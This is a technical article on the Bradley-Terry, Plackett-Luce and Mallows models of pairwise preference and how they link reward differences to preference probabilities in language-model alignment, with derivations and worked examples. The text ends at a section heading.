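# Bradley-Terry and Mallows models of pairwise preference in language-model alignment

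## Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry and Mallows models, both part of statistics since the 1950s, are formulas for how likely a person is to prefer one thing to another. Developers train language models partly on human choices, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They need a formula that connects these choices to a measure of how good a response is. This training is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Nearly all alignment methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only one number per response. Since 2024, some researchers have instead tried the Mallows family, whose models start from a central ranking of the responses and have a further parameter for how much people's rankings vary around it.

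### Preference labels and reward models

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifting into other politicians, stray search terms and calendar facts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known remedy, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

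The second step uses preference labels, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the judge chose. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write a label as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the winning response, and y_l the losing one. Often a language model has written both responses. Suppose the prompt comes from someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow, an example from Lambert. One response bluntly tells them to practise, sleep, and stop overthinking. The other opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. A judge who picks the second response produces one label, but another judge may well pick the first.

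Labs often ask people to compare responses because absolute scores are harder to collect. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, attribute this difficulty to the mix of criteria involved, since a summary can be coherent but unfaithful, or faithful but far too long. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with Atari games and simulated robots and found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than scores and equally useful for learning. Their contractors compared two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer the average query. If a contractor judged the clips equally good, the researchers recorded half a vote for each, and if the contractor couldn't compare them, the researchers dropped the pair. Some later datasets also record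 the strength of a preference, although the standard Bradley-Terry model uses only its direction. For example, Amini and colleagues note that the Llama 2 team offered judges four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure".

A reward model scores responses in place of people. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response that the language model tries, and Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people supply them all. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In the usual design that Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with one small linear layer on top. It takes a prompt and a response as input, and the added layer converts the internal state at the last token into a single number, the reward.

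### The sigmoid of a reward difference

To train such a model on choices, developers need a rule that converts rewards into probabilities. Take responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r_A and r_B. The Bradley-Terry model puts the pairwise preference probability, the chance that a judge prefers A to B, at

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. It is the link function here, which turns a difference of rewards into a probability.

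| Reward gap, r_A − r_B | P(A over B) | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by e, about 2.7. Reversing the sign of the reward gap gives the complementary probability, so if A is preferred to B with probability 0.73, B is preferred to A with probability 0.27.

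One route to the formula starts from weights. Give each response the positive weight exp(r), and suppose that a judge picks each response with a probability proportional to its weight. Between A and B this gives

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), which is the sigmoid of r_A − r_B. The model assumes that the probability of choosing each option is proportional to its weight. Writing the weights as exponentials adds no further assumption, since any positive number is the exponential of some number. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the proportionality follows from an axiom proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options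 are available. The proportionality also implies that odds multiply along a chain, which can be checked against data. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 4 to 1, or in 80% of comparisons.

The other route treats the judge as noisy. On each comparison the judge perceives r_A plus a random error and r_B plus another, and picks whichever perceived value is higher. Let the two errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. Such an error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Now write a for exp(r_A) and b for exp(r_B). The perceived value of A falls below t with probability exp(−a·e^(−t)), and that of B with probability exp(−b·e^(−t)). A wins if its value lands at some t while B's lies below t. So multiply the density of A's value at t by the probability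 that B's is lower, and add up over all t:

P(A over B) = ∫ a·e^(−t) · exp(−a·e^(−t)) · exp(−b·e^(−t)) dt.

Substituting u = e^(−t) reduces this to a times the integral of exp(−(a + b)u) from 0 to infinity, which is a / (a + b). That is the formula of the first derivation again. Amini and colleagues state the same equivalence as a theorem about language-model rewards. (They give the variance of the difference between the two errors as 1. That is its scale; the variance is π²/3, about 3.3.)

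Hamilton and colleagues report a rationale for choosing a Gumbel distribution, which Thompson and Singh gave in 1967. Thompson and Singh treated a sensation as produced by many small stimuli. If the sensation's strength depends on the strongest stimulus, the noise tends towards a Gumbel distribution for most common kinds of stimulus. If it depends on the average, the noise tends towards a normal distribution, which gives the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. That model replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve and in practice usually fits about as well.

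Researchers disagree about where the noise comes from. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each annotator has their own utility for each response, and the Gumbel term perturbs that annotator's judgement. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) attributes the randomness to differences between people. In its example, a language model recommends dinner recipes, and each diner adds a private taste to a recipe's base appeal. The algebra is the same, but a probability of 0.73 for A over B means in the first case that one annotator would pick A about three times in four, and in the second that about three in four people prefer A.

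### Fitting rewards to labels

In practice nobody knows the rewards. Developers have the labels and work backwards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Equivalently, they minimise the average over all labels of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Each training step raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability under the current rewards that the rejected response would be preferred, so less expected labels change the model more.

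A sports example from Hamilton and colleagues carries over to text. Take three responses F, G and H to one prompt, and put each pair before 15 judges. F beats G by 10 to 5, G beats H by 10 to 5, and F beats H by 12 to 3. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these counts exactly: F should beat G in 4 comparisons out of 6, G should beat H in 2 out of 3, and F should beat H in 4 out of 5. The rewards are the logarithms of the weights. Here is how that solution compares with some others:

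| Rewards of F, G, H | P(F over G) | P(G over H) | P(F over H) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1.39, 0.69, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.591 |
| 2.77, 1.39, 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.662 |
| 6.39, 5.69, 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.591 |

The reward differences in the second row minimize the loss. With these differences, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number, here 22, 15 and 8, as in any Bradley-Terry model fit by maximum likelihood.

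A finite best fit does not always exist. If F had won all of its comparisons, raising its reward would always have improved the fit. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that, however the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Preference datasets for language models routinely violate this condition because many pairs have only one label. The rewards stay finite in practice because one neural network has to produce all of them from the text, and because developers limit its training. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The size of the reward gaps in a finished reward model therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training.

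### Rankings of more than two responses

When judges rank several responses at once, the Plackett-Luce model applies the same weights by filling the ranking from the top. It draws the first-place response with probability proportional to exp(r), removes it, and repeats the draw among the remaining responses until none are left. If F, G and H have weights 4, 2 and 1, the order F, G, H has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 8/21.

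The pairwise probabilities do not change. F ends up above G in three of the six possible orders: F, G, H with probability 8/21, F, H, G with 4/21, and H, F, G with 2/21. The sum is 14/21, or two thirds, exactly as when F and G meet alone. For three responses with any weights a, b and c, A finishes above B either by taking first place or by taking second place after C:

a/(a + b + c) + c/(a + b + c) × a/(a + b) = a/(a + b).

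Adding independent Gumbel noise to each response's score and sorting the responses by the results produces a Plackett-Luce ranking. Whether response A ranks above response B depends only on their two noisy scores, so the pairwise probabilities still follow the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who switches from pairs to Plackett-Luce rankings therefore gets more information from each prompt and keeps the same link function. A Mallows model is also a distribution over rankings, but its pairwise probabilities depend on the responses' positions in a central ranking.

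### From chess to language models

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them. The Elo ratings used in chess are closely related to it. Hamilton and colleagues list applications from wine tasting to journal citations and animal behaviour. This wide use made it an obvious candidate when machine-learning researchers needed a model of choice.

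Christiano and colleagues adopted the Bradley-Terry model in 2017. Their judges compared video clips, so they summed the rewards of each clip's individual moments and let the probability of choosing the clip grow with the exponential of that sum. They credited Bradley and Terry and likened the result to the Elo rating system, with a difference in predicted reward corresponding to a difference in rating points. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace the model's use from that work to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established RLHF as the standard way to align language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, keeps the same formula. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still writes that most preference tuning relies on Bradley-Terry models.

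The 2017 version had a feature that is missing from the loss Lambert gives for language models. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers uniformly at random, which changes the probability to

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05.

Allowing for random answers keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, however large the reward gap. A gap of 3 gives 0.91, compared with 0.95 under the plain sigmoid. The stated reason for the allowance is that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. The allowance also reduces the effect of a wrong label on the loss. If the rewards favour A by 6 but the judge chose B, the loss is about 3.0 instead of 6.0.

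### Agreement and the scale of the rewards

That 10% was the same for every pair of clips, so it capped agreement at the same level for all of them and could not represent that people agree more about some questions than about others. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this only through the size of the reward gap.

Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example, as in the last row of the table, leaves every probability unchanged. Because judges only compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their rewards to a mean of zero. Raheja and Pochhi also call the reward "scale-free", but this is wrong because doubling the rewards, as in the third row, makes the fit worse.

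The scale carries information because the noise has a fixed spread. If the Gumbel errors have scale τ instead of 1, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / τ).

A reward gap of 1 with noise scale τ = 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73, and so does a gap of 2 with τ = 2. These cases can't be distinguished from the labels alone. The standard model sets τ to 1 for every prompt, so the fitted reward gap depends on both the difference in quality and the noise in people's judgments. If the noise is equally strong for every prompt, this only changes the units of reward. If it varies between prompts, two pairs of responses with the same true difference in quality will get different reward gaps, with the wider gap where people judge more consistently.

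*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to using a single Bradley-Terry scale for preference datasets that mix questions from many domains, some much harder to judge than others. It compares this to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. The paper describes the noise as Gaussian, as in Thurstone's model, but the objection applies to both models.

Fitting a single reward gap also hides disagreement between annotators. Suppose that half of them favour A with a reward gap of 3 and the other half favour B just as strongly. The pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* defines as the average over annotators, is (0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.50. The best-fitting gap is therefore zero, as it would be if every annotator had found the two responses equally good.

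*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which applies the Mallows family to preference training, illustrates the problem with two prompts. People agree on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" but not on the best US city to live in. A Bradley-Terry reward model can fit both prompts, with wide reward gaps between answers to the sum and narrow gaps between cities. But a narrow gap could mean either that the cities are about equally good or that people rank them differently. The Mallows family is meant to separate these cases, using a central ranking for the order of the responses and a dispersion parameter for how closely people follow it.

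## How the Mallows model gives pairwise probabilities

A Mallows model assigns a probability to every possible ranking of a set of responses, but a preference label compares only two responses. Statisticians have derived pairwise probabilities from these rankings in two ways, which can give different results for the same model.

### Probabilities of whole rankings

Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses to it. A Mallows model has two parameters, a central ranking of the responses and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. The probability of any ranking is

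P(ranking) = φ^d / Z,

where d is the ranking's distance from the central ranking and Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The central ranking has distance 0, so it is the most probable one. Each further unit of distance multiplies the probability by φ. At φ = 0.5, for example, a ranking at distance 3 is one eighth as probable as the central ranking. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, liken such models to the normal distribution, with the central ranking in the role of the mean and φ in the role of the spread.

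Some papers define φ differently. Hamilton and colleagues write the probability as proportional to exp(−φd), so their φ is the negative log of the dispersion and is large when people agree.

The model also needs a definition of distance. The Spearman distance takes the difference between each response's ranks in the two rankings, squares it, and adds up the squares. The Kendall distance is the number of pairs whose order differs between the two rankings. Chen and colleagues use both in *MallowsPO*, under the names Mallows-θ for the Spearman Mallows model and Mallows-φ for the Kendall Mallows model. With three responses, central ranking A, B, C, and φ = 0.5, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

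| Ranking, best first | Spearman distance | Spearman probability | Kendall distance | Kendall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 256/393 = 0.651 | 0 | 8/21 = 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 64/393 = 0.163 | 1 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 64/393 = 0.163 | 1 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 4/393 = 0.010 | 2 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4/393 = 0.010 | 2 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 1/393 = 0.003 | 3 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

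In the last row, A has moved from first place to third, C has moved from third to first, and B has stayed second, so the Spearman distance is 2² + 0² + 2² = 8. All three pairs have changed order, so the Kendall distance is 3. The main text of *MallowsPO* misprints this Spearman distance as 4. The last term in its sum compares rank 1 with rank 2 instead of rank 3, and even then the terms add up to 5. The appendix gives the correct value.

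The same φ implies much more agreement under the Spearman distance, because Spearman distances are larger. The two distances can also order rankings differently. Chen and colleagues compare two departures from the central ranking A, B, C, D. The ranking B, A, D, C swaps two neighbouring pairs, while A, C, D, B drops B by two places. Both reverse two pairs, so the Kendall Mallows model makes them equally probable. Their Spearman distances are 4 and 6, so at φ = 0.5 the Spearman Mallows model makes B, A, D, C four times as probable as A, C, D, B.

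The difficulty of computing Z depends on the distance. Z is a sum over every possible ranking, and ten responses have more than 3.6 million rankings. For the Kendall distance, the sum factors into a short product, 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) and so on, with one factor per response. With φ = 0.5 and three responses, Z is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The Spearman distance has no such shortcut. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2018) report in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* that computational cost had limited the model's use to the Kendall distance. They developed estimation methods for any distance that stays the same when the items are relabelled.

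### Two accounts of a label

In the pair-by-pair account, a judge compares each pair of responses separately, and each comparison has its own random element. The judge may therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with such a cycle, so the judge discards all the judgements and starts again, reporting a ranking only when they are all consistent. A preference label is one of the separate judgements, taken before any are discarded.

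In *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings*, Joe and Verducci (1993) trace the Mallows model to a general family that Babington Smith proposed in 1950. The family has one free probability for each pair of responses, so ten responses require 45, and statisticians considered it computationally intractable. In 1957 Colin Mallows studied several simple subclasses, including the Spearman and Kendall models. Chen and colleagues credit the later general form, which allows an arbitrary distance, to Persi Diaconis's 1988 work.

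In the whole-ranking account, each judge already has a complete ranking, drawn at random from the Mallows distribution, and a label reports the order of two responses in it. The pairwise preference probability is then a sum:

P(A over B) = total probability of all rankings that place A above B.

*Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi, 2014) assumes a Mallows distribution over whole rankings and studies an algorithm that can compare items only in pairs. The algorithm must use these comparisons to estimate the most probable ranking, the item most likely to come first, or the distribution itself.

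Which account is more plausible depends partly on how the labels were collected. A contractor who picks one of two responses makes a single judgement and has no chance to discover a cycle. Other datasets start from rankings. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that the InstructGPT team asked people to rank several responses to each prompt, then converted each ranking into all the pairs it contained. Pairs from one ranking can't form a cycle, so the whole-ranking account is the natural one for them. It can also apply to an isolated pair if the judge has a settled ranking of all the candidates in mind.

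### Pairs under the Spearman Mallows model

The pair-by-pair account connects the Spearman Mallows model to Bradley-Terry. If each response has a reward r and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each pairwise judgment, ten responses need ten rewards instead of 45 separate probabilities. Statisticians call the resulting distribution over rankings the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model.

To find the probability of a ranking, multiply the probabilities of all the judgements that agree with it. Each judgement contributes exp(r) for the winner, divided by the sum of the two responses' exponentials. The denominators are the same for every ranking, since every ranking contains each pair once. In the numerator, a response contributes exp(r) once for every response below it. With n responses,

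P(ranking) ∝ exp( Σ (n − rank) × r ),

where the sum runs over the responses and ∝ means "proportional to".

Now let the rewards fall by equal steps of −2 log φ from each place in the central ranking to the next. A response with central rank c has reward 2 log φ × c, and the exponent becomes −2 log φ × Σ (rank × c), plus a constant. Expanding the square in the Spearman distance gives

Σ (rank − c)² = constant − 2 Σ (rank × c),

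because every ranking contains the same ranks and therefore the same sum of squared ranks. The exponent is thus log φ times the Spearman distance, plus a constant, and the probability of the ranking is proportional to φ^d. Chen and colleagues give this argument as a sketch of Mallows's own result.

The Spearman Mallows model is therefore what remains when judges follow a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced rewards and discard their cycles. For a single judgement, before any discarding,

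P(A over B) = σ(−2 log φ × s) = 1 / (1 + φ^(2s)),

where s is the rank gap, the number of places by which A is above B in the central ranking. This is the Bradley-Terry sigmoid with the gap in rewards replaced by a rescaled gap in ranks. At φ = 0.5 the odds for the higher response are 4 to 1 at a gap of one place and 16 to 1 at a gap of two, which gives probabilities of 0.800 and 0.941.

The whole-ranking account gives other values. From the table of six rankings, A is above B in A, B, C, in A, C, B, and in C, A, B:

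P(A over B) = (256 + 64 + 4) / 393 = 0.824.

For a gap of two places, A is above C in the first three rows:

P(A over C) = (256 + 64 + 64) / 393 = 0.977.

The discarded cycles account for the whole difference. Suppose a judge compares all three pairs in each of 425 rounds. The expected counts for the six rankings are 256, 64, 64, 4, 4 and 1, which are the numerators in the table. The other 32 rounds are cycles: 16 in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and 16 in the opposite direction. The judge prefers A to B in 340 of the 425 rounds, or 80%. Discarding the cycles removes 16 rounds in which A beat B and 16 in which B beat A, leaving 324 against 69, or 82.4%. For A and C, the split goes from 400 against 25 to 384 against 9. The majority's share rises each time because the same number of rounds is removed from both sides.

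The two kinds of cycle are equally common because, as Hamilton and colleagues describe, any cycle of three is exactly as probable as its reverse under the Bradley-Terry model. Equivalently, odds multiply along a chain.

Under the whole-ranking account, the Spearman Mallows model has no link function at all, because the rank gap alone does not determine the probability. The number of other responses matters, and so does the pair's place among them. At φ = 0.5, two neighbours in the central ranking have these probabilities of appearing in their central order:

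| Responses ranked | Pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the only pair | 0.800 |
| 3 | first and second | 0.824 |
| 4 | first and second | 0.823 |
| 4 | second and third | 0.846 |

A Plackett-Luce ranking does not have this problem, since its pairwise probabilities are those of Bradley-Terry. With weights of 16, 4 and 1 for A, B and C, it gives 0.800 for neighbours and 0.941 for first against third, the same as the Spearman Mallows model judged pair by pair. But it gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 16/21 × 4/5, or 0.610, while the Spearman Mallows model gives 0.651. The same Bradley-Terry rewards can thus lead to two different distributions over rankings, depending on whether judges choose items from first place down or compare every pair and discard results that contain a cycle.

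Chen and colleagues mix the two accounts. They first use the whole-ranking account, defining the preference probability as the chance that a ranking drawn from the model places one response above the other. For the Spearman Mallows model, they then use the rescaled sigmoid from the pair-by-pair account, and they call it "inconsistent". Their theorem avoids a contradiction by assuming that the labels follow the sigmoid. A developer with labels on isolated pairs can make the same assumption. If the pairs come from complete rankings, the rescaled sigmoid only approximates the Spearman Mallows model, and at φ = 0.5 it slightly understates how consistent people are.

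Peter McCullagh published a geometric version of the link to Bradley-Terry in 1993. Hamilton and colleagues explain that he represented rankings and pairwise results as points on a sphere, which gives the Spearman Mallows model and the Bradley-Terry model the same form. He added that they are not strictly equivalent. The Mallows model describes complete rankings, and its parameter is a ranking, in which adjacent items are always one place apart. The Bradley-Terry model describes results for pairs and allows any set of ratings, so the gaps between adjacent items can vary.

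### Pairs under the Kendall Mallows model

The Kendall Mallows model has an even simpler pair-by-pair account. Suppose that every judgement agrees with the central ranking with the same probability,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + φ),

for any A ranked above B, however far apart they are. A judgement that disagrees is φ times as probable as one that agrees. A ranking that reverses d pairs therefore has a probability proportional to φ^d, with d the Kendall distance.

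At φ = 0.5, each judgement agrees with the central ranking two times in three. In 27 rounds of three judgements, the expected counts for the six rankings are 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, which are again the numerators in the table. The other six rounds are cycles, which make up 22% of rounds here, compared with 7.5% in the Spearman case. The two directions of cycle are also no longer equally common. In four of the six cycles A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the other two run in the opposite direction.

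Discarding these cycles leaves the preference probability for neighbours unchanged but raises it for the more distant pair. The judge prefers A to B in 18 of the 27 rounds and in 14 of the 21 that remain, which is two thirds both times. The judge prefers A to C in 18 of the 27 rounds and in 16 of the 21 that remain, so that proportion rises from two thirds to 0.762. Under the whole-ranking account, the probability therefore grows with the rank gap, even though every separate judgement was equally reliable.

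For a rank gap of s places, the whole-ranking account gives

P(A over B) = (s + 1) / (1 − φ^(s+1)) − s / (1 − φ^s).

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used this result, which the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) attributes to Mallows. When A is ranked below B, the probability that A is preferred to B is 1 minus the formula's value with the two responses swapped.

The formula comes from building a ranking by inserting one response at a time, in the order of the central ranking. The central ranking puts each new response below all those already inserted, so the new response adds one reversed pair for each response it lands above. It therefore lands above v responses with probability proportional to φ^v, regardless of how the earlier responses are ordered. Later insertions don't change the order of earlier responses, so responses that the central ranking puts below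 B don't affect the probability that A ranks above B. Building the ranking from the bottom up shows the same for responses that the central ranking puts above A.

That leaves A, B and the s − 1 responses between them. First rank all of these except B. A lands below u of the others with probability proportional to φ^u, where u runs from 0 to s − 1. Then insert B, which lands above v responses with probability proportional to φ^v, where v runs from 0 to s. A ends up above B whenever u + v is at most s − 1. There are t + 1 ways for u and v to add up to t, so

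P(A over B) = (1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + sφ^(s−1)) / [(1 + φ + … + φ^(s−1)) × (1 + φ + … + φ^s)].

Summing the series gives the shorter formula above. At φ = 0.5, the probability is 1/1.5, or 0.667, for a gap of one place and 2/(1.5 × 1.75), or 0.762, for a gap of two. These match the counts of 14 and 16 out of 21 in the table. For a gap of three, the probability is 0.838.

Unlike the Spearman Mallows model, the Kendall Mallows model therefore has a true link function under the whole-ranking account, which depends only on φ and the rank gap. This function is not the Bradley-Terry sigmoid, because the odds do not multiply along a chain. At φ = 0.5, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair of neighbours but 3.2 to 1 for A over C, whereas Bradley-Terry requires 4 to 1. The survey also notes that no pair has a probability strictly between φ/(1 + φ) and 1/(1 + φ), since the higher-ranked item is preferred with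 probability 1/(1 + φ) even when the two are neighbours.

According to the survey, when gaps are large, the increase in probability from one gap to the next shrinks roughly in proportion to s × φ^s, so labels soon stop distinguishing a response far below A from one even further below. Pairs are therefore much more useful for learning which of two responses ranks higher than for learning which of two others is further from a third.

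### The Mallows-RMJ model

Feng and Tang looked for a distance that would make choice probabilities easy to compute for sets larger than a pair. Under the Kendall Mallows model, the probability that someone picks a given item from several on display has no simple formula, and the best existing method relied on a fast Fourier transform. They replaced the Kendall distance with the reverse major index (RMJ), which depends only on neighbours in the observed ranking. Whenever a response is directly above one that the central ranking puts higher, the RMJ increases by the number of responses below the upper response. In a ranking of three, a reversal between first and second place adds 2 and one between second and third adds 1.

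| Ranking, best first | RMJ distance | Probability at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2/21 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 |

The six probabilities are the same numbers as under the Kendall distance, but B, A, C and B, C, A have changed places. As a result, all three pairs now have the same probability. A is above B in rankings with a total of 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 out of 21, A is above C in 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, and B is above C in 8 + 2 + 4 = 14. Feng and Tang prove that this holds in general. For any number of responses and any rank gap, the whole-ranking account gives

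P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + φ).

The Kendall Mallows model assigns this probability to a single judgement before any cycles are discarded. Under the Mallows-RMJ model, this probability also applies to pairs read from complete rankings.

The proof builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, starting with first place. The first draw picks A, B, C and so on with probabilities proportional to 1, φ, φ² and so on. Each later draw assigns the same weights in a new order, which starts with the next remaining response below the one just placed, continues to the bottom of the central ranking, and then wraps round to the top. If B takes first place, C is therefore more likely than A to take second, by 2 to 1 at φ = 0.5.

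Few people would rank responses that way. Feng and Tang defend the index because differences near the top of a ranking matter more to people than those near the bottom. But B, C, A puts the best response last and has distance 1, whereas B, A, C only swaps the top two and has distance 2. The index is also not a distance in the usual sense, since the distance from A, B, C to B, C, A is 1 and the distance back is 2. Feng and Tang acknowledge this asymmetry and find no theoretical reason to prefer either the index or the Kendall distance. They defend the index mainly for its simple formulas and its fit to data. None of this affects someone who uses only the pairwise probability, which is a constant error rate of φ/(1 + φ).

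Christiano and colleagues' reward model allowed for random answers, which also limited the probability to a maximum of 0.95, though a larger reward gap still raised it towards that maximum. In the Mallows-RMJ model, every pair already has the maximum probability, which would be 0.95 if φ were about 0.053.

Tang and Feng later applied the model to language-model training. They suggest that using only the order of responses makes it robust to noisy labels and to errors in the assumed model, and that this robustness may explain their experimental results. The drawback is that the probability does not indicate whether two responses are neighbours or at opposite ends of the ranking.

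These models also differ from Bradley-Terry when people choose among more than two responses. Under both the Kendall Mallows and Mallows-RMJ models at φ = 0.5, people asked for the best of A, B and C choose A four times as often as C. If B is removed, the odds for A over C fall to 3.2 to 1 under the Kendall model and to 2 to 1 under Mallows-RMJ. Luce's axiom, from which the Bradley-Terry formula follows, requires the odds to stay at 4 to 1.

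### The link functions side by side

Work on language-model alignment uses three formulas for pairwise probabilities: the rescaled sigmoid from the pair-by-pair account of the Spearman Mallows model, the whole-ranking formula for the Kendall Mallows model, and the constant from the Mallows-RMJ model. The first three rows below use φ = 0.5. The last row uses the rescaled sigmoid with φ = 0.71, chosen to match the Kendall value at a gap of one place.

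| Link function | Formula | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled sigmoid (Spearman) | 1/(1 + φ^(2s)) | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | >0.999 |
| Kendall | (s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s) | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.996 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 1/(1 + φ) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Rescaled sigmoid, φ = 0.71 | 1/(1 + φ^(2s)) | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.999 |

The first two rows differ partly because Spearman and Kendall distances are measured in different units. Chen and colleagues use this to approximate the Kendall link by σ(−log φ × s), a sigmoid that agrees with it at a gap of one place. With φ = 0.5, this gives the last row of the table. The rest of the difference comes from shape, since the Kendall probability rises more slowly than a sigmoid with the same starting point. At a gap of ten places with φ = 0.5, people prefer the lower-ranked response about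 once in 230 comparisons under the Kendall link, once in 1,000 under the matched sigmoid, and once in a million under the rescaled sigmoid.

The rank gap depends on which other responses are in the ranking. Chen and colleagues give an example with three responses, where swapping either pair of neighbours gives a Spearman distance of 2. If 97 further responses separate one of these pairs, its rank gap grows from 1 to 98, and swapping the two gives a distance of 2 × 98², or 19,208. Although the two responses haven't changed, the model now gives the lower one almost no chance of being preferred. A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so there is no obvious complete list to rank. Chen and colleagues point to versions of the Mallows model for infinitely many items. The Mallows-RMJ link avoids this problem for pairs because it uses only the order of the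 two responses.

All three link functions have the same limits as φ changes. For a rank gap of three places:

| φ | Rescaled sigmoid | Kendall | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | >0.999 | 0.997 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.838 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.653 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As φ approaches 0, every judge prefers the response that is higher in the central ranking, even when the two are neighbours. Chen and colleagues associate this limit with prompts that have a clear, standard answer. As φ approaches 1, the two responses in any pair become equally likely to be preferred. The shorter Kendall formula can't be evaluated at φ = 1, because both of its denominators are zero, but the longer one gives s(s + 1)/2 divided by s(s + 1), which is one half for any gap. Even unlimited labels could not reveal the central ranking in that case.

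## What the dispersion parameter adds to Bradley-Terry

Chen and colleagues base MallowsPO on a split of the reward into two factors:

reward(prompt, response) = dispersion(prompt) × scaled reward(response | prompt).

The scaled reward is minus the response's rank in the central ranking, so first place scores highest. The factor that Chen and colleagues call dispersion is c(x) = −2 log φ(x), where φ(x) is the dispersion parameter for prompt x. Despite its name, this factor grows as people agree more. Winata and colleagues write φ(x) for the factor in their survey, so their φ(x) is close to 0 where Chen and colleagues' φ(x) is close to 1.

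With this factor, the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities can be steep for "1 + 1 = ?" and shallow for a question about the best US city. The plain sigmoid has the same shape for all prompts, equivalent to c(x) = 1, or a φ of about 0.61. How much this flexibility helps depends on the values that the scaled rewards may take.

### Free rewards absorb the factor

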